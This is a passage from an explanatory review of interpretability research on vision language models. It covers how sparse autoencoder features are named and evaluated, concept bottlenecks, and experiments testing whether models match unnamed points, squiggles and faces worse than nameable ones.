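The rule gives the label "handlebar". To check the label, a researcher takes 200 held-out close-ups of bicycles. A handlebar is visible in 80 of them, and the feature is active in 50, of which 20 show a handlebar. Precision is the share of images activating the feature that fit the label, 20 ÷ 50 = 0.40. Recall is the share of images fitting the label that activate the feature, 20 ÷ 80 = 0.25. The F1 score, the usual way to combine them, is 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.31 here.

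The feature tracks the joint well, even though its label is poor. If the joint is visible in 50 of the close-ups and the feature is active in 45 of those, its precision and recall for the joint are both 0.90. The naming rule doesn't flag poor labels, because it returns the nearest word however far away that word is. "Bicycle" would have had perfect precision, since every picture shows one, but a recall of only 0.25, so judging labels by precision alone favors vague ones. Adding "the joint between the head tube and the top tube" to the list might help, but only if the text encoder places that phrase near pictures of the joint, and it may have been trained on few captions that describe the joint.

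Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CFM*, found that the nearest-word rule works well for general features but fails for fine-grained ones. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 features on CLIP's vectors for image patches, in such a way that a small first group of features had to rebuild the vector alone and later groups added detail. The vector of a later feature therefore holds only what the earlier ones left out. A feature for leatherback turtles might hold little of what makes something a turtle, and its nearest word could be misleading. They fixed this by finding each feature's parents, the more general features that are nearly always active when it is, and adding their vectors before looking for a word:

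the word v with the highest cos(d + the parents' vectors + b, T(v)).

To test the names, Wittenmayer and colleagues showed people the images that activated each feature most and asked them to describe the feature in one or two words. These descriptions were closer in meaning to the assigned names than to names drawn at random from the same set. This test is easy to pass, since "handlebar" would also be a better name for the joint than a random word. The researchers say the naming could still be improved.

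Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse CLIP*, built sparse features into CLIP itself. They gave its final layer 72 times as many dimensions, did not allow negative values, and trained the whole model from scratch on pictures and captions. Most of the resulting features respond to both images and text, so they could name a feature by running 98,619 words through the text encoder and seeing which activated it most. They report that words and images matched well for most features, but they give examples rather than a score for naming accuracy.

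Some examples show how much a label can leave out. One feature responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but the words that activate it most are mainly city names. The researchers call it "British", though a label based on the top word alone would probably have been the name of a city. Another feature responds to both dog roses and rose hips. A third changed during training from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", so even a good label may fit only one stage of training. Qin and colleagues also tested some labels by intervention. They connected the encoder to a language model, turned down the features for one word and turned up those for another, and the model's descriptions of pictures shifted from the first word towards the second. A label has better support if it predicts the result of an intervention than if it only matches the right pictures.

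A label need not come from a fixed list. Lanza, Lee and Wermter (2026), in *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models*, showed a large vision language model the five images that most activated a feature and asked it what they had in common. An earlier version of this method had blacked out every part of the image that didn't activate the feature. Lanza and colleagues kept the blacked-out areas but added a question and answer about each image. They then used CLIP to test whether each label matched its own images better than every other label did. The share of labels that passed rose from 15 to 45 per cent.

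The new method also produced far fewer visual labels, 470 against 1,391, along with 132 that covered both images and text. Part of the improvement may come from leaving harder features unlabelled, and the smaller set had an easier test if each label was compared only with others in its own set. Even counting 2,291 labels based on text, more than 2,000 of the 5,000 features that Lanza and colleagues examined got no label. Their method gives none when the examples don't suggest a shared concept, which is more informative than returning the nearest word but doesn't explain why no shared concept was found.

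### Comparing features with human annotations

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, started from existing human annotations. One of their two collections contains bird photographs annotated with 312 attributes, such as wing colour or belly pattern. For each attribute, they looked for the feature whose activity best matched the annotations, as measured by F1 score. They also tried combinations of up to three features, counting a combination as active if any feature in it was active.

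Combinations of features consistently matched the attributes better than single features did. A sparse autoencoder can therefore represent an attribute across several features even when no single feature on the list corresponds to it. The researchers also trained a linear probe for each attribute directly on the image vectors. On the birds, every sparse autoencoder they tried scored well below the probes, so the original vectors contained information about named attributes that the features had not isolated.

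A feature can also match an annotation by accident. If most of the birds with striped bellies stand on branches, a feature for branches will look like a feature for stripes. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to make pairs of pictures that differ in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain belly and a striped one. They measured how often features switched on when their matched attribute was added and switched off when it was removed.

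On the birds, the two tests gave different results for TopK, a common type of sparse autoencoder. Matches with the annotations improved as dictionaries grew to about 2,000 features, but responses to the edited pictures began to worsen at a much smaller size. Larger dictionaries also have more chances of a lucky match. Even a sparse autoencoder with random weights matched the annotations better as it grew, so the researchers subtracted its score from the others.

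In this evaluation, a feature can match only something on the annotators' list. A feature that tracked a real but unlisted difference between birds would count as a failure to match. Klotz and colleagues in effect acknowledge this when they say that the quality and detail of the annotations limit the result.

### Forcing predictions through named concepts

A concept bottleneck makes the labels part of the model instead of adding them later. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues gave the design its name in 2020. A first stage g turns the image x into a score for each concept on a list, and a second stage f makes the prediction from the scores alone:

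prediction = f(g(x)).

A bird classifier of this kind might score "striped belly" and "yellow beak" and choose a species from those scores. This design in effect builds in the nameability requirement, because only named features are supposed to affect the output. But unnamed information can still affect it, because each score is a number with many decimal places. In training, the first stage may learn to use small differences in the "yellow beak" score to pass on something else about the bird.

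The accuracy that a bottleneck costs might seem to measure how much a model relies on things without names. Recent figures vary widely, mainly because the bottlenecks restrict different things. The strictest is that of Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues (2026), in *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings*. They replace CLIP's vector for an image with a weighted mix of the text vectors c for words in a vocabulary:

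new vector = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K)Q.

The weights are positive and add up to 1, and training pushes most of them towards zero. Q is a rotation that moves the mix towards the region where image vectors lie, and it is the same for every image. The mix leaves out anything about the image that no combination of the words can express.

At the other extreme, *DisParQ* (Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) uses no words. Its bottleneck sits on DINOv2, an image encoder trained without captions, and describes each image with at most 16 part concepts from a dictionary of 1,024. Every location in the image belongs to exactly one of these concepts. Each concept also comes with a code for how the part looks in that image, such as the type of wheel. The dictionary comes from images alone, and people inspect a concept by looking at examples of it.

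The table gives accuracy in per cent with and without each restriction. ImageNet is a standard test of recognising objects, Food101 covers dishes, and Flowers102 covers kinds of flower. Figures are comparable only within a row, because the models and test methods differ between rows.

| Source | What the prediction can use | Test | Unrestricted | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peirone and colleagues | A mix of word vectors | ImageNet | 61.9 | 48.0 |
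| Peirone and colleagues | A mix of word vectors | Food101 | 80.9 | 62.7 |
| Peirone and colleagues | A mix of word vectors | Flowers102 | 63.4 | 32.1 |
| Wittenmayer and colleagues | Features named afterwards | ImageNet | 80.2 | 78.9 |
| Qin and colleagues | Features named afterwards | ImageNet | 78.0 | 77.1 |
| Pardyl and colleagues | Part concepts without names | ImageNet | 83.4 | 83.2 |

The classifiers of Wittenmayer and colleagues and of Qin and colleagues use the features and not their names, so their small losses don't show that names are nearly enough. Giving every feature the same arbitrary name would leave the accuracy unchanged. Such a system could use the joint feature from the invented example in full detail even if it were named "handlebar".

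The large accuracy losses that Peirone and colleagues report don't show that CLIP relies heavily on unnameable things either. The restricted model lost half its accuracy on flowers, even though the test, for flowers and dishes alike, was to match each image to a name. A more likely explanation is that the vocabulary, which came from ImageNet captions, fit flowers poorly. The geometry may also contribute, because image vectors and text vectors occupy different regions, and even a good mix of word vectors may not come close to an image vector.

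The results for video support the first explanation. The vocabulary came from captions of the same kind of footage used in one of the tests, where the model picks which of five clips fits a text. When the clips came from different videos, replacing the original vectors with concept weights reduced accuracy only from 84.9 to 81.4 per cent. On a separate test of video similarity, the concept weights agreed with human judgements better than the original vectors did, with a correlation of 0.56 against 0.52. This is partly to be expected, because the test covers similarity in things like location and main action, which people have words for.

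A result from Pardyl and colleagues comes closer to measuring what category labels omit. When they removed the codes for how each part looks and kept only which part was where, a linear classifier's accuracy fell by 12.2 percentage points. Knowing that an image contains a wheel, a lamp and a door is evidently less useful than also knowing what they look like. People could describe some of those differences in appearance, so the drop reflects both information that has no name and information that could be named but is missing from a short list of labels.

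### Why a feature may have no good label

A feature without a good label might represent something that people have no concept of, but there are several more ordinary explanations. Each predicts a different result when researchers change one part of the procedure:

| Possible cause | Test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The vocabulary is too small | Add words and phrases, and keep the reading method | A new candidate has high precision and recall on held-out images |
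| The reading method is poor | Read the same vector by another method, with a comparable vocabulary | A fitting label appears |
| The concept is split across features | Combine features and test the group on edited images | The group follows the concept although no member does |
| The concept lies on a curved surface | Vary the thing gradually and record which features are active | Neighbouring features take over from each other along the range |
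| The feature represents nothing definite | Compare it with features of an untrained sparse autoencoder | It responds no more consistently than they do |
| People have a concept or could form one, but have no word | Show people examples and test them on new images | They pick out the right new cases |
| People have no such concept | Rule out the other causes, then train people for longer | They still fail, although the feature is consistent and the model uses it |

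The LatentLens experiment ran the second test on a large scale, and the bird annotations were an example of the third. The evidence for the fourth comes mainly from language. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) examined how the language model Llama 3.1 represents things that vary continuously. The model's vectors for the days of the week lie roughly on a loop, and its vectors for colours lie roughly on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue running around it. When the researchers gradually moved an activation from "Wednesday" to "Thursday", the probabilities of the model's answers also changed smoothly, so the shape affects the output.

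A sparse autoencoder describes activations with straight directions. It can cover a curved surface with a few features that together span the whole surface, or with many features that each cover a small patch. Bhalla and colleagues found that trained sparse autoencoders tend to do an untidy mixture of both. A feature that covers one patch of the colour surface might be active for a narrow band of reds, like red-27 in the argument about fineness of grain. No ordinary word fits that band, although "colour" fits the whole surface and "red" fits a larger region of it. Bhalla and colleagues warn that someone who inspects such features one at a time may find no meaning in them or imagine a false one.

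They therefore look for groups of features that tend to be active together, or that tend to exclude each other as neighbouring tiles do. On artificial data with a known answer, this method recovered the original surfaces without labels. Whether VLM features lack labels for the same reason is an open question, but the test is easy to apply to them. A researcher could take a feature that seems to respond to the bicycle joint, change the angle between the tubes in small steps, and see whether other features become active in its place.

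The order of the tests matters. The absence of a human concept is the most interesting explanation and the easiest to reach by mistake, because any of the other causes produces the same blank or misleading label. Supporting this explanation requires evidence that the feature is consistent, that the model uses it, and that people can't learn to recognise what it responds to.

Pardyl and colleagues ran a small version of that last test. They showed 120 people examples of concepts from three systems and asked which of four regions in a new image showed the same concept. People were right 69 per cent of the time for the wordless part concepts and 53 per cent for the features of Wittenmayer and colleagues, which come from an encoder trained on captions. Guessing would give 25 per cent. The two systems differ in more than their use of language, so the gap doesn't show that captions make concepts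 harder to recognise. But people evidently can learn many of these concepts from pictures alone, without being given a word for them. Their errors are weak evidence that there are concepts people can't form, since they had seen only a few examples and hadn't practised.

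## Experiments on matching things with and without names

A VLM often gives a wrong answer about a picture when a simple readout of its own activations gives the right one. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) measured this gap in four VLMs that Siddharth Karamcheti and colleagues had built by joining different vision encoders to the same language model. Training had left the encoders unchanged, so each VLM contained the same encoder that was tested alone. One test used SPair-71k, a set of about 71,000 pairs of photographs in which people have marked corresponding points on two objects of the same kind. As in the bicycle test, one picture has a reference dot and the other has four lettered dots. To test an encoder alone, the researchers compared its vector for the reference dot with its vectors for the four options and took the most similar option as its choice.

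The encoder DINOv2 chose correctly 53.6 per cent of the time. The VLM built on it was right 22.5 per cent of the time, slightly below the 25 per cent expected from guessing and below the 29.8 per cent it scored with a blank image. In matching points between two pictures of the same scene, the encoder scored 81.9 per cent and the VLM 17.0. All four encoders beat their VLMs on all six tasks, which included judging which of two objects is closer to the camera and which paintings share a style.

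The VLM mostly preserved the information, since readouts from the language model's layers still worked, apart from some drops in the last layer. Fu and colleagues then trained one component at a time on 5,000 examples of each task, keeping the number of adjustable weights the same. On most tasks, training the language model helped more than training the encoder or the connecting layers. They concluded that the main problem is that the language model fails to use visual information it already has.

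Liu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representations inside the Language Model*, examined values, the vectors that attention passes from one position to another. The picture normally comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones, so the wording of the question can't influence the values for image patches. In the VLM LLaVA-OneVision, the best-performing set of values placed 46.1 per cent of SPair-71k points close enough to the right spot, compared with 36.9 per cent for the vectors entering the language model. The language model had therefore made the correspondence easier to read out.

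Liu and colleagues also compared the values with the model's answers to the same questions. On 234 questions about art style, the values were right and the answer wrong in 33.3 per cent of cases, and the reverse happened in 6.0 per cent. On 200 questions from SPair-71k, the figures were 7.5 and 2.5 per cent. The values were right on 41 per cent of the SPair-71k questions, not far above the model's 36 per cent. Unused information therefore explains many of this model's mistakes about style but few of its mistakes about matching parts.

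### Named and unnamed points

Shahgir and colleagues propose that VLMs answer matching questions by turning what they see into words and comparing the words. In their account, this works for a bicycle's pedal, but for the joint at the front of the frame, a model uses a vague or invented description and gets the match wrong. If they are right, the model's answers should fall further behind the readout in accuracy when the reference point has no name.

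To test this, they sorted questions from SPair-71k by their reference point, which gave 11,362 named and 11,792 unnamed items. They tested each model in three ways. It answered with a letter immediately, or it reasoned in writing first, or the researchers ignored its answer and read the match from its activations. For the readout, they took the vectors covering a square of 30 by 30 pixels around each point. A square usually covers several vectors, and averaging them would lose detail, so the researchers used MaxSim, a measure that Omar Khattab and Matei Zaharia introduced in 2020 for searching text. If the REF square has vectors r₁, r₂, … and an option's square has vectors x₁, x₂, …, then

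MaxSim(REF, option) = the sum, over every rᵢ, of the largest similarity between rᵢ and any xⱼ.

Suppose the REF square has two vectors. If their closest matches have similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 in square A, and 0.8 and 0.6 in square B, then A scores 1.6, B scores 1.4, and the readout selects A. The calculation uses no training and no words. However, it is given the correct locations, whereas the model has to find the marks in the pictures. This is one reason Zhang (2026) disputes the whole explanation in *Seen but Unsaid*.

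The table gives percentage accuracy for four of the eight models that Shahgir and colleagues tested on these photographs. The readout figure comes from each model's best layer, and the readout gap is that figure minus the higher of the two answer scores.

| Model | Reference point | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Readout | Readout gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Named | 36.6 | 57.4 | 68.7 | 11.3 |
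| Qwen3-VL-2B | Unnamed | 32.4 | 42.2 | 60.2 | 18.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Named | 53.8 | 65.3 | 68.6 | 3.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Unnamed | 40.3 | 47.9 | 61.6 | 13.7 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Named | 28.1 | 34.0 | 56.8 | 22.8 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | Unnamed | 24.8 | 30.0 | 47.4 | 17.4 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Named | 34.3 | 46.7 | 56.7 | 10.0 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | Unnamed | 28.2 | 34.4 | 51.1 | 16.7 |

Six of the eight models had a larger gap for unnamed points, as predicted. InternVL3.5-2B and Gemma3-4B had a larger gap for named ones. Gemma3-4B's gap was 12.3 points for named ones and 8.4 for unnamed ones. Shahgir and colleagues explain both exceptions by the models' being barely able to do the task. This is plausible, because both models' immediate answers are close to chance, but it limits the hypothesis to models with some ability to match parts.

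Much of the difference between named and unnamed points appears only when the model writes before it answers. If we instead subtract the score for immediate answers from the readout's score, InternVL3.5-8B has nearly the same gap for named and unnamed points (22.4 and 22.9 points), and Qwen3-VL-2B has a larger gap for named ones. Only Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B still have a clearly larger gap for unnamed points. Shahgir and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of the verbal reasoning internally, which would fit the Qwen results. For the other models, the results on photographs mainly show that names help once a model can write them down.

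Qwen3-VL-2B's written reasoning shows how names help. Asked about a point on an aircraft, the model wrote that REF was on the nose cone, described each option, found that C was also on the nose cone and chose C. In an unnamed case, REF was at the top of a car's rear window. The model described it that way but then gave the same description to both B and D, and chose B, which was at the bottom of the window. It had a good English phrase for the location but misjudged which option the phrase fitted, which is a mistake about what was in the picture.

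### The same point, with and without a description

Pedals and joints differ in more than their names, since a pedal sticks out from the bicycle, while the joint is one of several places where similar tubes meet. The readout was also less accurate for unnamed points, by 7.0 percentage points in Qwen3-VL-8B, so at least some of them are harder to match even before words are involved.

In *SOCO*, Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) asked models about the same points in different ways. Their dataset covers 100 kinds of object and animal, and every marked point has a description, such as "Center point of the front left wheel of a bus". The researchers showed a model a picture with four lettered points and specified one of them with a second picture with the matching point marked, the description, or both. They counted an answer as right only if the model chose the correct point under four different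 arrangements of the letters. A model that guessed once and kept choosing the same point would score 25 per cent, while one that guessed afresh each time would score about 0.4 per cent.

All seven VLMs did better with the description alone than with the marked picture alone. The most accurate model rose from 34.2 to 54.0 per cent. However, without the second picture, the models no longer had to find a mark in one image and carry it over to another, so the improvement may not be due only to the words. Adding the description while keeping both pictures is a fairer test. In that test, five models gained between 9.4 and 13.6 points, one gained 0.7, and the model that had been best at matching from pictures lost 3.4. A readout from DINOv2, which had no description, scored 81.0 per cent on the same four-way choice.

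These results suggest that most VLMs find a part more easily from words than from an example. They don't show that unnamed parts are harder to find, because every point in the collection has a description. As further evidence, Zhang mentions a 2026 finding by Qiu and colleagues that VLMs rely on semantic labels when they judge whether two things look the same.

Words may also affect the visual vectors themselves, though Liu and colleagues found only a small effect. When they put the object's name before the picture, the best values placed 46.5 per cent of SPair-71k points correctly, up from 46.1. An irrelevant sentence lowered the figure to 45.8, and the wrong object's name lowered it to 44.9.

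### Shapes and faces

Photographs vary in lighting, size and much else, so Shahgir and colleagues also made their own pictures. For shapes, they used ten familiar outlines, such as a star, and the random squiggles described earlier. Each question used two images, which showed the same four shapes in different positions.

| Model | Shapes | Immediate answer | After reasoning | Readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
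| Qwen3-VL-2B | Familiar | 54.1 | 97.3 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 29.0 | 27.3 | 74.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Familiar | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 57.1 | 37.7 | 86.1 |
| Gemma3-12B | Familiar | 72.7 | 91.8 | 98.5 |
| Gemma3-12B | Squiggles | 40.2 | 42.9 | 89.3 |

The contrast is much larger than with the photographs. Qwen3-VL-2B answered 29.0 per cent of squiggle questions correctly and the readout 74.2 per cent, a gap of 45.2 points. The gap was 2.7 points on familiar shapes when the model had time to reason. But when it answered immediately, it was 45.9 points behind the readout on familiar shapes too, so having a name made little difference to the gap unless the model could write out its reasoning first.

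Reasoning in writing before answering reduced Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy at matching squiggles by 19.4 points. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 8.4 points, while the two Gemma models gained slightly. In one example, Qwen3-VL-2B described the REF squiggle as a tangled mass with a "roof-like" structure on top, then chose option B because it decided that only B had such a roof. Shahgir and colleagues regard descriptions like this as hallucinated. Even a partly true description can do harm if it is vague, because it may fit several squiggles and the model then has to use it to choose among them. Writing can also reduce accuracy on things that have names. On celebrities it could recognise, Qwen3-VL-2B dropped from 77.1 to 59.2 per cent when it reasoned first.

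The face test used pictures of celebrities and of invented people. An image generator produced four new pictures of each person, with different poses and lighting, so that any quirks of the generator would affect both groups. All the faces were of East Asian men, so the models couldn't match people by sex or ethnicity. A model counted as knowing a celebrity if it could name him from at least one of the four pictures.

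Qwen3-VL-8B matched 83.9 per cent of known faces and 65.7 per cent of unknown ones when it answered immediately. Its readout gap was almost the same for both, at 7.6 and 8.4 points, because the readout was also much less accurate for unknown faces (74.1 per cent against 92.8). Most of the model's difficulty with unknown faces was therefore already in its activations. The model presumably also saw pictures of the celebrities whose names it knows often in training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the name from that of familiarity.

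Shahgir and colleagues found a similar advantage when models matched paintings by style. After reasoning, Qwen3-VL-8B was right 73.0 per cent of the time for painters it could identify and 37.2 per cent for the others. However, the researchers counted two paintings as having the same style if the same person had painted them. The test therefore favoured naming, because a model that could identify who painted each picture could answer correctly without comparing styles.

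### Counting different words

If models match familiar shapes by name, the names should appear somewhere in their activations. Shahgir and colleagues looked for them with the logit lens, which converts an intermediate activation to the nearest word in the model's vocabulary. For a patch of a star, activations in the middle layers of Gemma3-12B decoded to unrelated words such as "and". Those at around layers 31 to 33 decoded to "triangle" and "pointed", those at about layer 34 to "star", and those in the deepest layers to "five", presumably for the star's five points. A patch of a celebrity's face yielded his name and then the name of his band.

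To compare whole sets of pictures, the researchers collected the words for all the patches of each shape and calculated how much the sets for two shapes differ. For sets A and B, the Jaccard distance is

D(A, B) = 1 − (number of words in both sets) ÷ (number of words in either set).

For example, if the words for a star are "star", "pointed" and "white" and the words for a circle are "round", "circle" and "white", the shapes share one word out of five, and the distance is 0.8. If the words for one squiggle are "line", "white" and "legs" and the words for another are "line", "white" and "curve", they share two words out of four, and the distance is 0.5. The researchers averaged the distance over all six pairs of shapes in each picture and then over all the pictures.

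From layer 4 onwards, familiar shapes and faces had larger average distances than unfamiliar ones in both Gemma3-12B and Qwen3-VL-8B. Shahgir and colleagues point out that the measure uses only the top word for each patch, so it misses some differences, and that it ignores synonyms. The measure also doesn't check whether the words fit, so two squiggles that gave completely different but equally irrelevant words would have a distance of 1. Sensible words appear in Gemma3-12B only after about layer 30, so the larger distances in its earlier layers are weak evidence about names.

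### Teaching a model what to call a squiggle

Squiggles are both nameless and more complicated than stars, so the comparison so far can't show that the missing names cause the errors. Shahgir and colleagues therefore kept the squiggles and gave them names. They trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma3-4B on pictures with one or two squiggles, using questions such as "What is this shape called?" and "Which object is the arrow, A or B?" No training question included two images, so the models got no direct practice at matching shapes across images.

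The table shows how often each model then matched the squiggles correctly when it answered immediately.

| Names taught | Example | Qwen3-VL-2B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 29.0 | 30.5 |
| Ordinary nouns | brick | 86.0 | 50.5 |
| First names | John | 70.2 | 41.0 |
| Random strings | 5F1FT3 | 62.8 | 65.1 |

All three kinds of name helped both models. A string like "5F1FT3" has no meaning that could suit a squiggle, so the improvement can't depend on the model matching the shape to an existing human concept. A discrete tag that the model reliably attaches to only one shape seems to be enough. Ordinary nouns worked best for Qwen3-VL-2B, but this is weak evidence that their meanings mattered, since random strings worked best for Gemma3-4B. Each noun was also only one token long, while the random strings averaged about 4.7, and Shahgir and colleagues think length may have affected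 how easily each model learned the names.

Qwen3-VL-2B learned to call one squiggle a brick, and in its written answer it even described the shape as "a rectangular block with a roof". The concept was wrong for both squiggles, but the model applied it to both in the same way, so the name still worked as a tag and the match was correct.

The logit lens results were consistent with this. After training, the Jaccard distances between squiggles in Qwen3-VL-2B rose to about the level for familiar shapes. The distances were highest with ordinary nouns and lowest with random strings, and accuracy followed the same order.

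The names alone may not explain why the model matched squiggles better after the training, because learning ten names also means learning to tell ten shapes apart. The readout became more accurate after the training, so the vectors for the squiggles had changed in a way that could make them easier to compare even without names. One could separate the two effects by teaching a model the same name for two different squiggles. If the model matches by name, it should start confusing the two, even if a readout can still tell them apart.

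### Training on the matching task

Shahgir and colleagues also trained the two models to match squiggles across images, using 1,000 pairs of pictures and no names, then tested them on shapes they had not seen. Qwen3-VL-2B got 98.7 per cent right on new squiggles of the same complexity, up from close to chance before training. On medium-sized mazes, which are made of straight lines on a grid and look nothing like squiggles, Qwen3-VL-2B scored 90.5 per cent and Gemma3-4B scored 99.3. Accuracy fell as the shapes got more complicated. Qwen3-VL-2B scored 61.4 per cent on squiggles drawn through 100 anchor points instead of 30, and 62.8 per cent on the largest mazes.

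If direct training makes a model this accurate on unnamed shapes, matching does not require names. Shahgir and colleagues conclude that names are sufficient but not necessary, and that VLMs rely on them because of the models' usual training rather than a limit in the architecture.

Training on squiggles also improved Qwen3-VL-2B on photographs and faces. The accuracy of its immediate answers rose from 41.1 to 60.4 per cent for unknown faces and from 77.1 to 89.8 per cent for known ones. On SPair-71k, however, accuracy rose by 15.7 points for named reference points and by only 5.7 for unnamed ones. Gemma3-4B showed the same pattern on a smaller scale. If the training had mainly taught the models to match things without names, accuracy on unnamed points should have risen at least as much as on named ones. The models may instead have learned something more general that helps with any matching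 question, such as how to find the REF mark and connect a shape with the letter beside it. That would also fit the modest improvement in a test without lettered options, where Qwen3-VL-2B had to describe the differences between two scenes. Its average score, as marked by another model, rose from 4.5 to 5.1 out of ten.

### Labels that are not words

The model trained on matching had less wordlike activations, with lower Jaccard distances, than the model that had learned ordinary nouns, but it was more accurate (98.7 per cent against 86.0). Shahgir and colleagues take this as a sign that the matching-trained model compares shapes directly, without labelling them first.

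A low Jaccard distance can't rule out all labels, because the logit lens translates every activation into the nearest vocabulary item. If the model gave each shape an internal code that was far from any word, the lens might return the same few irrelevant words for every shape, and the distance would be low even though the model had labelled each one. Krojer and colleagues' comparison of reading methods showed that the logit lens can miss even content that people have words for.

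The success on mazes is better evidence against labels. A model that had memorised a private label for each squiggle in training would have none for a maze. It might still build a code for any new shape from reusable parts, such as where the corners are and which way the lines run, and then compare the codes. But labels would then differ from other representations only in degree. A word such as "brick" covers many different shapes and leaves out what distinguishes them, whereas a code detailed enough to tell every squiggle apart leaves out very little, so there is little reason to call it a label.

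An experiment could test for coarse labels by changing one squiggle into another in small, equal steps and offering neighbouring steps as options. If the model sorts shapes into a limited number of private categories, it should confuse two steps within a category but distinguish equally similar steps on either side of a boundary. If it compares the shapes directly, its errors should increase gradually as the options become more alike. The lower accuracy on very complicated squiggles fits both explanations, because either method could miss fine detail.

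Private codes would not satisfy the existing-word version of the nameability requirement, because no human language has words for them, and they would satisfy the own-label version only if the model could output them. Models could match some nameless shapes before anyone trained them to. When Qwen3-VL-8B answered immediately, it chose the right squiggle 57.1 per cent of the time, more than twice the rate of guessing, so something about the shapes must have influenced its answers. The same model did much worse when it wrote its descriptions out. That is hard to explain if, as a defender of the requirement could argue, it had been relying on rough internal descriptions such as "tangled" or "spiky" that were sometimes enough to single out the right option.

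## Whether the missing name explains the failure

Shahgir and colleagues gave their readout the locations of the marked spots, which the model has to find for itself. Zhang objects that a readout with this advantage can't measure the gap between what the model has worked out and what appears in its answer. *Seen but Unsaid*, a preprint by Zhang alone, therefore uses a probe that has no more information than the model has when it answers. It concludes that missing names do not explain the gap.

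The advantage matters most for shapes. Zhang's second picture contains exact copies of the four shapes in the first, moved to new places, so the vectors for REF and its copy are almost identical as soon as they leave the vision encoder. A readout like the one Shahgir and colleagues used scored 100 per cent on squiggles in Qwen3-VL-8B, mainly because the two drawings are the same. It would have scored just as high if the language model had never compared them.

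### A probe with no extra help

Zhang's probe reads one activation, at the position where the model produces its letter. By then, attention could already have brought information there from both pictures. Zhang reduced the activation to 256 numbers, trained a simple classifier to predict the right letter from them, and tested it on new questions.

The probe's accuracy needs a fair comparison, because a model may favour certain letters whatever the pictures show. Suppose its score for C is always two points too high. It will then choose C on many questions where its scores, with those two points taken off, favour the right letter. Zhang corrected for this by calibrating the answers. If ℓ is the list of the model's log-probabilities for A, B, C and D, calibration computes

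new scores = Wℓ + b,

where training questions fix the weights W and the constants b. If the calibrated answers are as accurate as the probe, the model's output already contained everything the probe found. If the probe still does better, the activation contains something about the right answer that the four scores lack.

Before calibration, Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41 per cent of squiggle questions correctly, and the probe got 64 per cent right. For Qwen3-VL-2B, the figures were 31 and 36 per cent. The gap between the probe's accuracy and the model's was similar for squiggles and nameable shapes, differing by only 1.8 points in the 8B model and 2.8 points in the 2B model. The table shows the gap that remained after calibration.

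| Model | Shapes | Probe minus calibrated answers, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Squiggles | 21.3 | 17.9 to 24.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Nameable | 19.0 | 14.8 to 23.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Squiggles | 6.0 | 2.2 to 9.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | Nameable | −0.2 | −5.0 to 4.4 |

The 8B results support Zhang, with large and similar gaps for both kinds of shape. The 2B results support Zhang less clearly, because calibration removes the gap for nameable shapes but leaves one for squiggles, as Shahgir and colleagues would predict. A rough calculation from the published intervals, treating the two sets of questions as independent, puts the difference between the two gaps at just above zero to about 12 points for the 2B model, and −3 to about 8 points for the 8B model. A small effect of names on the gap is therefore still possible in both models, but the 8B figures rule out anything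 like the 29-point contrast that Shahgir and colleagues found for the same model. Zhang bases the conclusion on the 8B model and reports this contrast only for two sizes of Qwen3-VL.

### What an equal gap leaves open

Nameable shapes were still much easier. Qwen3-VL-8B got 63 per cent of them right, compared with 41 per cent of squiggles, and the probe's accuracy rose by about as much.

This limits what the equal gap can show. Information about a match can get lost between the image patches and the answer position, or between the answer position and the letter. Zhang's gap measures only the second loss. If a model used names to work out which shapes match, the result would reach the answer position more often, and the probe and the answers would improve together, as they did. So the equal gap is evidence against missing names causing the second loss, but they could still contribute to the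 first. If the gap were measured from a readout at the marked spots, which is close to 100 per cent on exact copies, it would be about 59 points for squiggles and 37 for nameable shapes in the 8B model.

That difference may not be due to the names. Zhang matched the two kinds of shape for size and line thickness, but a star is still simpler than a squiggle and far more common in training pictures. The 8B model also seems not to have relied fully on names even when it had them. Asked separately, it could usually name the REF shape, and it always found the letter beside a shape that the question named. Doing these two steps of the verbal method in sequence would have given about 82 per cent, but the model scored 63 per cent, which suggests that it did not reliably combine them in a single pass.

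### Where the two studies agree and conflict

Both studies find that VLMs often give the wrong letter even when their activations contain enough information for the right one. They also agree that nameable things are easier to match, and that a model can learn to match without learning any names. They disagree about whether the missing name explains why a model answers wrongly despite having that information, partly because they measured different things.

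| | Shahgir and colleagues | Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| What the readout receives | Vectors at the marked spots | The activation at the answer position |
| What it is compared with | The better of immediate and reasoned answers | Immediate answers, before and after calibration |
| Written reasoning | With and without | Without |
| Qwen3-VL-8B on nameable shapes, immediate answer | 99.7% | 63% |
| Points in photographs of objects | Sorted into named and unnamed | Not sorted |

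The two accuracies for nameable shapes are surprisingly far apart. Zhang used a different answer format and warns against comparing absolute accuracies across the studies, but doesn't isolate what made the task so much harder. A model that is right 99.7 per cent of the time has almost no room for a gap, so some of the contrast that Shahgir and colleagues report for the 8B model may come from how easy its familiar shapes were.

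The difference in how the studies treat written reasoning is probably more important. For several models, names helped most when the model could write them down before choosing. Zhang took every answer from a single pass, so Zhang's experiments don't test that effect. Both studies could be right if names mainly help models reason in writing, while some other fault causes the mismatch between their immediate answers and their activations.

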